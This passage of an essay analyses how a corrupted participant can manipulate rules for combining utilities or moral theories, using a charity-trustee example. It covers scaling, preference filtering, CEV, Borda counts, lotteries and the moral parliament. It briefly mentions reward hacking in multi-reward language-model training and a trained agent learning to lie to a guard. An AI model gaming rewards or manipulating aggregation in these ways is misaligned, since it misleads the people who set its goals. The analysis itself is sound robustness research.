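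After scaling, each smile adds 0.02 to the first component, so a world where everybody smiles scores 2 higher on it than a world with no smiles. The 95th smile lowers the second component by 4.8, which is more than the first component's entire range, so the best world has exactly 94 people smiling. The second component would need only 1/240 of the first one's weight to keep the optimum at 94. It would need about 1/31 under variance scaling and about 1/17 under range scaling.

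Armstrong defends this result. A component that strongly penalises a few worlds rules out only those, whereas one that favours a single world would, if it prevailed, rule out all the others. It seems fair to him that the first kind should usually prevail on the few worlds it penalises. Reversing the values of both components in the toy model removes this advantage. The component that now favours only the worlds with more than 94 smiles has no influence at equal weights, and needs nearly twice the other's weight to prevail.

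That is a reasonable bargain when the components are honest, but it gives a corrupted one an incentive to present its demands as objections. With three options on the charity's menu, Q still cannot gain enough to force X. But suppose he gets six trivial variants of X added, then reports that he is equally happy with all seven versions and objects only to A and B. His average rises to 7/9 of his maximum, his divisor falls to 2/9, and he gives each version of X 4.5 points. That exceeds the honest trustees' total for B, which is 4.43 after rescaling for the longer menu. X therefore wins, and the breakdown point falls from 3/5 to 1/5.

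Duplicates cannot do this under range scaling, because a copy never changes a component's best or worst score. Duplicates do change the variance, but copies of X stretch the honest trustees' scaled scores as well as Q's, so Q gains too little to win.

### Variance scaling in trained agents

Engineers who train language models on several rewards at once have adopted a similar correction. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model produces several answers to one prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If engineers add the raw rewards before making this comparison, the reward whose scores vary most tends to dominate. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports this bias and rescales each reward by its variance. In tests on simple repeated choices, machine translation and instruction following, this consistently avoided reward hacking, in which a system scores well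 without doing what its designers wanted. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, describes a related method that subtracts each reward's group average and divides by its standard deviation before adding the rewards.

Scaling within a small group can let a reward strongly affect the total even when the answers barely differ on it. If one answer out of ten scores higher than the rest on some reward, and the others tie, it lies three standard deviations above the average whether it scored 0.01 more or 100 more.

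In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested variance scaling on moral theories. They built four grid worlds from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will hit a group of people unless someone intervenes at another person's expense. The agent moves one square at a time and can redirect the trolley by standing on a switch. In some versions it can also push a large man onto the track. The number of people in the trolley's path, $n$, varied from 1 to 10 during training. They scored the outcomes under two theories: utilitarianism, which counted everyone harmed, and deontology, which counted only people harmed by the agent's own action.

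In their variance voting, the agent in state $s$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{v_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \varepsilon}}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, and $v_i(s,a)$ is the expected total value, under that theory, of taking $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's actual policy. $\mu_i(s)$ is the average of $v_i(s,a)$ over the available actions, $\sigma_i^2$ is its variance across actions, averaged over the states the agent meets, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

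It matters that each theory's values are based on the actual policy. In one version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. A standard learning method computes each theory's values as if that theory will also control the next step. With those values, the agent often lied and then failed to push, an outcome both theories reject. The agent stopped making this mistake when the values were based on the joint policy.

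Under variance voting, the agent took stakes into account, becoming more willing to flip the switch as $n$ rose. It also compromised when it could push the man, divert the trolley towards two people or do nothing. If its credences in the two theories were fairly close, it diverted the trolley, although that was not the best option under either theory.

The trouble came with a "doomsday" action, which utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory ever favoured it and the agent never took it. But its presence on the menu changed many decisions from flipping the switch to doing nothing. The value of −300 greatly increased the variance of utilitarianism, so that its other preferences shrank. A calculation within a single decision shows the scale of the effect. With ten people in the trolley's path and no doomsday action, utilitarianism needs more than 50% credence to have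 the switch flipped. With the action available, it needs about 77%. (The trained agent averages over many states, so its thresholds differ.)

### How an option nobody chooses can decide the result

Q can use the same trick. Suppose he proposes a fourth option, D, which would ruin the charity and leave the trustees personally liable for its debts. Each honest trustee scores D at −30, so each one's range grows from 10 to 40. With D set to zero, their range-scaled totals are 3.8 for A, 3.9 for B and 3.0 for X. Q reports 1 for X and 0 for everything else, so X wins by 4.0 to 3.9. Variance scaling also fails, but by a smaller margin. No one supports D, and because the honest trustees now rank it last, the charity can adopt X without reaching the breakdown point as defined earlier.

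*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) recounts that Kenneth Arrow noticed this weakness in 1951, when he observed that scaling from 0 to 1 is sensitive to adding or deleting options that are worse for everybody. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that striking out such options before computing the scales fails as soon as a third theory with a small credence favours doomsday. Q can supply that support himself by reporting 1 for D and 0.99 for X. D then has to stay, and X still beats B by 3.99 to 3.9.

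Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, identify which options can be added harmlessly under range scaling. They call an option comparable if every individual is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. An option that all four honest trustees score at 5 could be comparable. P1, for example, would be indifferent between it and a fair coin toss between A and X. D cannot be comparable, because every honest trustee ranks D below every lottery over A, B and X. They prove that a group must add range-scaled utilities if it accepts standard conditions of rationality, unanimity and equal treatment, and requires that adding or removing comparable options never affect the ranking of the rest.

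They also argue that some dependence on other options is desirable. Suppose four of five kindergarten children prefer $x$, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to $y$, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child dies under $x$ and lives under $y$. Counting preferences between $x$ and $y$ favours $x$. Seeing how little the extra toy matters requires comparing it with an outcome other than $x$ and $y$, such as the four children's own deaths. In a second theorem, they therefore set each range using every possible option, available or not.

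Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish narrow scaling, done within each decision, from broad scaling, done across all the decisions an agent might face. They prefer broad scaling, partly because it allows a theory to have more at stake in some decisions than in others. Narrow scaling can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose theory R has 40% credence and ranks three options K < L < M, while S and T have 30% each and rank them L < M < K and M < K < L. When only two options are available, narrow scaling gives every theory the same gap between them, so the option favored by theories with more total credence wins. L beats K with 70%, M beats L with 70%, and K beats M with 60%.

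Broad scaling would stop Q from changing the result by adding D to the menu. But if D is among the options the trustees might one day face, it already widens their ranges. Q can still claim to care about nothing except getting X, and X then wins by 4.0 to 3.9 even when D is unavailable. Under broad scaling, a person with many serious concerns has less say in any ordinary decision than someone who claims to have only one.

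### Giving each theory a budget of votes

Ecoffet and Lehman also tested a method that doesn't rescale utilities. In their Nash voting, which is a different rule from Nash bargaining, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory, and the networks train against one another. Each network has the same budget of votes for an entire episode and can cast them for or against any action at every step. The agent multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence and takes the action with the highest total. The doomsday action had no effect on this method.

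Nash voting also ignored the stakes in a single trolley problem. The theory with the higher credence always won, whether one person or ten stood in the trolley's path, because both networks put all their votes on the action their theory preferred. When two trolley problems shared one budget and the stakes of the second were unknown, the networks saved some votes, which made the decisions somewhat sensitive to stakes. Nash voting also never chose the compromise of diverting the trolley towards two people, except for minor artifacts. It sometimes did so if the networks could not predict during training which theory they would face. So part of the problem was that each network could predict its opponent well enough to vote tactically, and the worst case assumes the same of Q.

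A theory can also gain by splitting into several versions if the designers scale budgets by credence and charge the square of the number of votes. Utilitarianism with 60% credence casts $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ votes and beats deontology with 40%, which casts $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Two versions of deontology with 20% each cast $2\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.89$ between them and win. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this by giving all theories equal budgets and multiplying the votes by credence afterwards.

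Their results are only suggestive, because they trained each variant once and judged the outcomes from plots. Nash voting often failed to settle, and it was completely unstable with two three-way trolley problems in a row. Variance voting was much steadier, although they constructed an artificial case in which it can never settle.

They also worry, though they did not test this, that under Nash voting a theory might benefit from leading the agent into situations where its rivals have much at stake and it has little. The rivals would use up their votes to prevent disaster, and the theory that had saved its votes would control later decisions. They suggest that techniques for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might help.

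## Removing hostile preferences before adding

Caps and scaling limit how much Q can add to the total, whatever he wants. Another approach is to remove his hostile preferences before adding up the utilities. Q's wish to ruin the charity would then count for nothing, but any ordinary interest he has in A or B would still count.

### Why sympathy does not extend to sadism

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding utilities, but in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice from the sum. This is hard to reconcile with his principle of preference autonomy, which, as *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes it, makes a person's own wants and preferences the ultimate test of what is good for him. By that test, if a sadist wants to watch someone suffer, watching is good for the sadist.

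Harsanyi argues that the person adding up preferences has a reason to satisfy them only because she sympathises with the people who hold them (quoted in Goodin, *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, 1995). Sympathy cannot oblige her to help a sadist cause needless suffering, because doing so clearly conflicts with sympathy. So she has no duty to help, no matter how many sadists there are or how much each would enjoy it. The sadist's other preferences still count. Goodin compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument against letting people sell themselves into slavery: if we respect people's choices because we value their freedom, we have no reason to respect a choice to give that freedom up.

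The argument fails if there are other reasons to count people's preferences. For example, one might see the total as a bargain among people who could otherwise obstruct each other. In the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a commenter proposed that an AI serving everyone should leave nobody worse off in expectation than if it had never existed. Another replied that this would protect a kidnapper, who would be worse off if his captive went free, while the captive would be no worse off if the captivity continued. But the first commenter pointed out that people who expect to lose have an incentive to shut the project down. Harsanyi's exclusion is therefore easier to defend for a benevolent planner than for a group that needs its hostile members to cooperate.

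### Preferences about what other people get

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a wider class, which he called external preferences. These are preferences about what other people get, and they can be kind as well as cruel. Suppose one family would gain 10 points from a playground and another would gain 10 from a library. Three neighbours have no use for either, but they like the first family and each give the playground 4 points for that family's sake. The two families have the same amount at stake, but the playground wins by 22 to 10 because the neighbours care more about the first family.

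Dworkin thought that such results violate citizens' right to equal concern and respect. His remedy was to give individuals rights that forbid the decisions external preferences are likely to produce. He did not think telling legislators to ignore these preferences would work, because voters would replace any legislator who did.

Goodin calls rights of this kind output filters, since they remove options whatever their utility. An input filter keeps all the options but excludes certain preferences from the count. For the charity, an output filter would strike X from the menu, while an input filter would keep X and exclude Q's malicious reasons for wanting it. Striking X requires someone to recognise that it is ruinous. Even with X gone and scores capped, Q could still tip the choice between A and B to A purely to spite P3 and P4. Goodin adds that counting a degrading wish insults the people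 it is aimed at, even if a right later prevents the result.

### Goodin's grounds for laundering

Goodin calls input filtering "laundering" preferences, in a chapter first published in 1986. He offers five grounds for it:

- A person's choices can misrepresent what he wants, for instance when he lacks information.
- People may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences on condition that everyone else does the same.
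- A person may have a preference that he wishes he did not have.
- Some of a person's preferences may imply others that he fails to acknowledge. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt probably has plans that depend on staying healthy.
- The reason for adding up preferences may itself rule some of them out, as in Harsanyi's argument from sympathy.

Goodin also applies the point about implied preferences to sadists. A sadist finds it more satisfying to kick a man than a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity. The sadist's pleasure therefore depends on public policy that respects his victim, even if he demands the opposite.

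All of these grounds except sympathy appeal to the person's own preferences, so whoever applies the filter can claim to serve him even when overruling him. But they give little reason to remove Q's hostile preferences. Q knows what X would do, and if X is all he wants, he gains nothing from mutual restraint. He may be proud of his malice, and he doesn't need anyone to respect the trustees' dignity to enjoy the charity's collapse. Only the argument from sympathy still applies, because it depends on the decision-maker's purposes rather than Q's. Laundering therefore works best on people who are partly hostile and regret it.

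Goodin argues that people also launder their own preferences when they decide things in public. Observers of Thai village meetings found that villagers often did not vote on public works the way they had said they would, and that community values gained importance during the discussion. One reason may be that a single vote hardly ever decides an election, so a voter has little to gain by voting for his own interests and may as well vote for what he thinks is right.

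A public meeting might restrain a trustee who is merely selfish, but Q would also learn from it to defend X in public-spirited language. Goodin concedes something similar about his proposal that legislatures extend their rules against insulting members to cover insults to citizens. A ban on racist speech in the chamber would not stop racist measures from passing, because their sponsors could leave their motives unstated. He values the ban mainly for protecting people's dignity.

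### Two filters for a whole population

Armstrong sketches two ways to filter preferences in *Combining individual preference utility functions*, a forum post about combining the utilities of all human beings. The first removes every preference about other people. This stops a majority from imposing its religion or culture on everyone else, but it also removes the wish that others have basic human rights or be free from oppression, along with most preferences about what kind of society to live in.

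The second filter removes only preferences for other people's suffering. It would still allow punishment that deters crime or gives a victim retribution, but not punishment for the sake of abstract justice. Someone who sincerely believes that the guilty deserve to suffer would therefore have some of their preferences ignored. Armstrong thinks the narrower filter might be an acceptable compromise, since people often care more about their own lives than about controlling others.

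He also asks how the narrower filter could distinguish wanting higher status from wanting others to have lower status. When two people compete for first place, the two wishes have the same object, because one person comes first exactly when the other comes second. Money seems to offer a better test, since one person can become richer without anyone becoming poorer. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes "money burning" games, in which some players make others worse off even at a cost to themselves. But the test does not isolate malice. Suppose a player cares only about how far his income exceeds his rival's,

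$$u = y_{\text{own}} - y_{\text{rival}}.$$

Suppose a person's utility $u$ is his own money minus his rival's. If he pays 1 to destroy 3 of his rival's money, $u$ rises by 2. He would make the same choice whether he thought of it as getting ahead or as bringing his rival down.

### Q changes his story

Suppose the trustees add up uncapped scores and use the narrower filter to remove any support that comes from a wish to harm others. Q reports 37 for X and 0 for A and B, and explains that he wants to see the other trustees' work destroyed. The filter sets his 37 points to zero, so B wins. If he instead says that X would give him a job he has always wanted, his report looks like an ordinary private interest, so the 37 points count and X wins.

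| Rule | Q's stated reason | A | B | X | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower filter, no cap | Malice | 32 | 36 | 0 | B |
| Narrower filter, no cap | Private benefit | 32 | 36 | 37 | X |
| Narrower filter, cap of 10 | Private benefit | 32 | 36 | 10 | B |
| All preferences about others removed, cap of 10 | Private benefit | 3.2 | 3.6 | 10 | X |

In the worst case, a component is chosen with knowledge of what the filter removes, so it always comes with the second explanation. The breakdown point then stays at 1/5 without a cap and 3/5 with one, the same as with no filter.

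The last row of the table shows that the broader filter can make manipulation easier. Trustees of a charity care mostly about the people it helps. If only a tenth of each honest score reflects the trustee's own interests, the filter removes the rest and leaves 3.2 points for A and 3.6 for B. Q's invented private benefit passes through the filter in full and wins even with the cap, so the breakdown point falls from 3/5 to 1/5.

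Range scaling after the filter would fix this by shrinking Q's support for X relative to the honest scores. However, it also enlarges whatever the filter leaves in the report of a trustee who admitted his malice. If only a slight private preference for A remains in Q's report, scaling turns it into a full point, which is enough to change the decision from B to A.

The trustees could ignore stated reasons and discount support for any option that everyone else ranks last. That would stop Q's story from working, but the rule would then filter preferences by how unusual they are, much as medians and trimmed averages do with scores, rather than by their content. It would also discount the vote of an honest trustee who was the only one to notice that both A and B were fraudulent.

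*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) points to a related difficulty by listing personal preferences based on external ones as a separate topic in its contents. Someone who despises a group may prefer to live on a street without its members. He can truthfully describe this as a preference about his own surroundings, so a filter can miss hostility even when nobody lies.

### Extrapolating people's better selves

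A filter that could read minds would not have to rely on the reasons people give. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should first work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and then act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

Yudkowsky's example of a malicious person is Fred, who decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that his real motive is hatred of Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to outgrow it. The AI concludes that a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so it does not count the killing as something Fred wants. This is close to Goodin's case of a preference that a person wishes he did not have, except that the AI discovers the real motive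 itself. If it could do the same to Q, his story about a job would not help him. Yudkowsky does not explain how to build such a system. A planted reward function would raise a further problem, since it contains no wish to be better that the AI could extrapolate.

Some people might remain malicious no matter how long they reflected. Yudkowsky replies that someone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something better, and that this standard also came from a human mind. Still, he considers a case in which only 20% of people turn out to care about niceness. The other 80% might then let anyone with enough computing power create innocent beings and torture them, or exclude the 20% from any further say. He calls this "a real possibility" under his proposal.

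Part of the essay does make it harder to act on a shared wish than to block one. Yudkowsky uses "coherence" for strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes are clear and predictable and no strong disagreement counters them. He writes, "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." Preventing a narrow range of futures would need less consensus than steering humanity into one. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%, so a simple majority would not be decisive.

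This asymmetry would make it very hard for Q to bring about X against four clear objections. But it could help him obstruct B, because he is one of five trustees and, if the rule relies on reports, can claim to object as strongly as he likes. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so we can't calculate whether Q would succeed. But if delay would ruin the charity anyway, Q needs only an easy way to block decisions.

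Later in the essay, Yudkowsky demotes these rules to "auxiliary dynamics", meaning features that might make the resulting world pleasant to live in but need not be part of the AI's initial procedure. He worries that if change requires too much agreement, humanity will struggle to replace a poor starting procedure with a better one. He therefore offers the asymmetry only as a tentative suggestion.

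### Who writes the filter

Whoever decides which preferences count as hostile can control the result. Someone who favours A can make it win by dismissing just over 4 of B's points as envy. If Q writes the filter, he can call the others' opposition to X malice towards him and remove all their scores. He would then get X with a single point of his own, even under a cap.

Goodin replies that laundering is a mild form of paternalism. Apart from the argument from sympathy, it relies on people's actual preferences, and it disregards some of their demands without forcing them to do anything. He wants officials to be free to override mistaken demands but still answerable to voters, who can judge the results afterwards. This arrangement suits cases where people are later grateful. It offers less protection against a filter-writer who can do irreversible damage before the next election.

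Another reply is to let the people whose preferences are being combined choose the filter. Armstrong suggests that people negotiating on equal terms might agree to remove preferences for others' suffering, and that a majority might support this. The charity's four honest trustees could then outvote Q on the wording. But if three of the five trustees were corrupted, they would control the filter as well as the vote.

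Yudkowsky prefers not to write moral rules into the starting procedure. He imagines careful terrorist programmers who want to build an AI without ruining the future, and asks what advice he would give them. He would not want them to program in their own principles, so he thinks he should not program in his. He expects that if he tried to list ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong. Leaving out moral rules does not make the programmers neutral, and he accepts that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision with large effects.

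As a safeguard, Yudkowsky would allow an off switch, such as a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. After a refusal, the programmers could start again from a different basis, such as an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts, because with many more they could keep going until they found an outcome that suited them. In the charity example, a corrupted judge could repeatedly reject B, but could not choose X unless the procedure itself produced it.

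## A parliament of components that vote

Ecoffet and Lehman think that a principle much like equal say points towards voting. Unlike a filter, a vote doesn't need anyone to judge what each component really wants. It also ignores the size of a component's numbers, so Q gains nothing by reporting nine million points for X. He can still misstate his ranking, add options to the menu and make deals, and how much these moves help him depends on the voting rule.

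### Following one favourite theory

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, observes that many people already handle moral uncertainty by following the theory in which they have the highest credence, a rule called My Favourite Theory. They call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to act accordingly. Gustafsson and Torpman, in *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014), argued for the rule partly on the grounds that it never requires comparing one theory's units with another's.

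The weakness of acting on the theory one has most credence in is that the result depends on how one counts theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone with 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism. If she divides the 90% evenly among ten versions of utilitarianism, each gets 9%. Egoism then has the most credence, and the rule may require an act that she is 90% sure is wrong.

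A corrupted component gains here when its rivals split, rather than by splitting itself into copies as it does elsewhere. An adversary could publish a paper that draws a fine but genuine distinction within the leading theory, then wait for readers to divide their credence between the versions. With enough such distinctions, a component with any positive weight can win, so the breakdown point measured by weight is zero. The charity's five trustees tie at 20% each, so any extra weight for Q gives him X.

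Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one if the person is certain that she will never face a choice on which they disagree. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reply with the case of Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. She doesn't know how much extra weight is right, so her 98% is split equally among 98 versions, which disagree in a few rare cases and so count as separate theories. Under the rule, she must follow utilitarianism even when what it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions.

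Gustafsson thinks this objection has to rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which is a different rule with its own problems. The second is that the 98 versions belong together, in which case there is a natural way to group theories and My Favourite Theory can use it. That second reply is fair, but it protects against Q only if people settle the grouping before they know whom it favours.

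### Favourite options and Borda scores

My Favourite Option picks the option that is most likely to be permissible. Splitting a theory into several versions doesn't change the result where the versions agree, because their credences still add up to the same total. Newberry and Ord compare the two rules using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner. Pork pie would be best for her own welfare and lentil curry worst.

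| View | Kira's credence | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| Vertebrate welfare matters too | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| All animal welfare matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should have the pork pie. Under My Favourite Option, she should have the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. In the charity, A and B each get 40% and X gets 20%. Q can break the tie by backing A.

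Both rules ignore everything below a theory's top choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show why this matters using the example of a judge, Julia, who is confident that a defendant is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. She could also convict him, or order a retrial that will probably avoid the riot. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks conviction first, then retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% credence in a second theory, which ranks retrial first, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in a third, which ranks acquittal first, then retrial, then conviction. Both rules tell her to convict, although 65% of her credence is in theories that rank conviction last.

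Borda scoring, the points system from the fifteen-voter example, uses the whole ranking. In MacAskill's version, described in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, an option gets one point for each option ranked below it. Weighted by credence, retrial scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 + 0.31 × 1 = 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70, so Julia orders the retrial. The method suits theories that rank acts but have no measure of how much better one is than another. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Kant's ethics is probably such a theory.

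With three options, Borda scoring also resists manipulation well in the charity. The honest trustees give A and B 6 points each and X nothing. Q can break the tie between A and B, but he can give X only 2 points, and two corrupted trustees can give it only 4. Forcing X takes three corrupted trustees, so the breakdown point is 3/5.

Adding near-copies of an option undoes this. Suppose Q adds six variants of X to the menu, each ruining the charity a little faster than the last. With nine options, first place is now worth 8 points. Every honest trustee puts A and B on top and X third, with the six worse variants below it. Together, the honest trustees give A and B 30 points each and X 24. Q adds 8 points for X, 1 for A and 0 for B, so X wins with 32 points to A's 31 and B's 30. As with the disastrous option D under range scaling, X is no longer anyone's last choice, so the formal breakdown point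 doesn't reflect the damage. The trick fails if the honest trustees treat all seven versions of X as tied for last.

MacAskill's remedy gives each option a size and scores an option by the total size of the options ranked below it. X and its variants share the size of one option, so A wins again. But somebody has to decide which options are variants of each other, and Q has an incentive to influence that decision.

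MacAskill also argues that tactical voting is no problem for a morally uncertain person. In a passage that Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* quotes, he points out that theories are not agents and cannot conceal their rankings, so anyone who misstated a theory's ranking would only be deceiving herself. This is right about one person thinking alone, but it doesn't apply to a trustee who fills in his own ballot. It also doesn't solve the problem of the six variants, because Q can add them without misstating anything.

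### Choosing a voter at random

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that better vote-counting cannot remove the problem of tactical voting. Their theorem covers any rule that always picks a single winner from everyone's rankings. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. With fixed weights, My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship of the theory with the most credence, so no theory can gain by misreporting. Under My Favourite Option and Borda scoring, a theory can sometimes gain by doing so.

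The theorem assumes that the ballots alone determine the winner. A rule that also uses chance can avoid its conclusion. Random dictatorship draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its first choice wins, so no voter can do better than to put their real favourite first. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with three or more options, random dictatorship is the only kind of strategyproof lottery that never selects an option everybody ranks below the same alternative.

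In the trustees' case, A and B would each have a 40% chance of being chosen, and X would have a 20% chance. The honest trustees would get 0.4 × 32 + 0.4 × 36 = 27.2 points on average, compared with 36 if B were chosen outright. Q cannot raise its 20% chance by inflating numbers or adding new variants of X, but three accomplices under false names would raise it to 50%.

The honest trustees cannot lower the probability of X either, however strongly they agree that it would be a disaster. That is hard to accept when the harm is irreversible. Even a component with a weight of 1% would have about a 63% chance of getting its way at least once in 100 independent decisions.

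### The moral parliament

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a way to give minorities the bargaining power they would have under a lottery, without running one. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know this and act as if an option's chance of being adopted equalled its share of the votes.

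If the delegates knew this, any bloc with 51 of 100 seats could ignore the rest. Because they expect a lottery, even a small bloc has something to offer. Bostrom imagines someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The parliament would mostly let him live selfishly but might have him donate some of his income to existential risk research, which utilitarianism regards as especially important.

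Newberry and Ord develop the idea and use the name "proportional chances voting" for the lottery that the delegates expect. Each delegate has one vote per motion. Before voting, delegates can trade votes across motions, propose new options or agree to support a compromise. This bargaining distinguishes the method from random dictatorship, where each ballot names the voter's favourite.

Suppose theory S has 70 delegates and theory T has 30. Each theory gives 10 points to its own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite and 6 to a compromise. If all the delegates vote for their own theory's favourite, S's delegates expect 7 points and T's expect 3. If T's 30 delegates and 30 of S's agree to vote for the compromise instead, S's delegates expect 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.6 points and T's expect 3.6, so both sides gain. The compromise then wins by 60 votes to 40. Adding weighted utilities would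 have chosen S's favourite, with 7 points against 6 for the compromise. Newberry and Ord see this willingness to compromise as an advantage of the parliament, because adding utilities tends to choose options that are excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on another.

The deal does mislead S. Its delegates agreed because they expected 7.6 points on average, and they receive 6.

For Kira's dinner, Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the lentil curry. Few delegates rank it first, but none strongly objects to it, and three of the four groups have reason to bargain against pork. A theory can't gain overall influence by assigning high stakes to every decision, because its number of delegates depends only on its credence.

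### A component that knows there is no lottery

Newberry and Ord admit that real members of parliament would see through the deception, at least over time, but they say we can stipulate that the delegates in an imaginary parliament do not. They suggest that a similar stipulation could also deal with the incentive to misreport preferences.

A person can keep such a secret from delegates she has made up, but not from someone who has read the rule and writes a component to exploit it. Whether it can be kept from trained components depends on how they are trained. Voting networks like Ecoffet and Lehman's could learn from decisions made by a real lottery and then vote in a system that always adopts the most popular option. That training would not constrain a component that an attacker writes by hand.

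Suppose each trustee has 20 delegates, and Q proposes that A could run in any of three towns and B in any of three others. The honest delegates care slightly about which town gets the programme. They expect a lottery, so splitting their votes seems harmless, because moving one vote between towns only moves a 1% chance between two good outcomes. The 40 delegates who prefer A split 14, 13 and 13, and the 40 who prefer B do the same. Q's 20 delegates all vote for X, which wins, even though it would lose to each of the other six options by 80 votes to 20 in a straight contest. The breakdown point is therefore 1/5. The secrecy has made things worse, since honest delegates who knew that the most popular option wins would have had a strong reason to unite.

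Q can also use the imaginary lottery to trade his votes. With the three original options, Q's sincere values are 10 for X, 5 for A and 0 for B. Without a deal, the vote is 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for X. Q offers to move his 20 delegates to A if P3 and P4 together move 25 of their 40. The vote would then be 85 for A and 15 for B. If the lottery were real, P3 and P4 would each expect 6.6 points instead of 6.4, P1 and P2 would each expect 9.7 instead of 7.2, and Q would expect 4.25 instead of 4. Everyone accepts, and the charity adopts A. But X could not have won against two blocs of 40, so P3 and P4 gave up B, their favourite, for protection they did not need.

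Bostrom wanted to rule out blackmail between delegates. In a comment reproduced in the forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he says he and Ord had not fully specified what this would exclude. A ban on threats probably wouldn't cover Q's offer anyway, because Q sincerely prefers to vote for X.

If the delegates are told the truth, a majority has no need to bargain, and if the lottery is run for real, X gets its 20% chance again. Changing how the parliament counts votes is a better answer to vote-splitting. Ranked-choice voting repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first-place votes and passes its votes to the next choice on each ballot. In the seven-option case, the votes for the various towns would collect behind one version of A and one of B, and X would be eliminated. However, Rethink Priorities notes that the first round can eliminate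 an option that everybody ranks second. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reject the method because moving an option up a ballot can make it lose.

Approval voting lets each delegate support any number of options, so similar options don't take votes from one another. In Rethink Priorities' version, delegates approve anything worth at least 80% of their best option. P1 and P2 value B at 8 out of 10, so all four honest trustees approve B, but only two of them, P1 and P2, approve A. Even if Q approves A, B wins by 80 delegates to 60. Two corrupted trustees still can't force X, but three can. The correct choice of B depends on the threshold, however. At 60%, all four honest trustees would approve both programmes, and Q could make A win.

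### Cycles and the order of business

When a parliament votes on two options at a time, its decisions can form the same kind of cycle as in narrow scaling, in which L beats K, M beats L and K beats M. Whoever schedules the votes can then choose the winner. K wins, for instance, if L faces M first and the winner, M, then faces K. Bostrom acknowledges that his model has no rule for setting the agenda. In the charity, no order of two-way votes would make X win, because four of the five blocs prefer either programme to it.

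Newberry and Ord call these cycles a major theoretical defect, but also say that avoiding fanaticism almost requires them, because Beckstead proved that an approach to uncertainty must be reckless, timid or non-transitive.

Gustafsson presses a related objection against My Favourite Theory, which he now rejects. A person has 50% credence in each of two theories and expects a new argument to move her to 60% in one of them, though she doesn't know which. She will then choose between a safe act, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky act, worth 5 on the theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. My Favourite Theory picks the risky act in either case. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the argument will support it, so the plan is worth

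$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 3.4$$

by that theory's standard, and by symmetry it is worth 3.4 by the other's. Always choosing the safe act is worth 4 on both. The rule has led her to a plan that every theory she takes seriously considers worse. Gustafsson argues that My Favourite Option, Borda scoring and variance scaling have the same problem.

A parliament that meets only after the argument has appeared also chooses the risky act, because 60 delegates favour it, 40 favour the safe one, and two options leave nothing to bargain over. If the parliament had met earlier to settle both possible choices, every delegate would have backed the safe plan. Bundling decisions differently can therefore change what the parliament does.

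A commenter on the *Polymath-style attack* post describes a harsher case with a single decision. An option is vastly worse than the alternative under one theory but slightly better under another, and the second theory wins because it has slightly more credence. If the person is on his deathbed, he can't compensate the first theory in later decisions. Other commenters suggest that delegates could bargain before they know which decisions will arise, or that the person could add dummy bills that the delegates believe are real. Dummy bills give the first theory something to trade, but they give Q even more if he can recognise them, since he can concede every fake bill in exchange for support on a real one.

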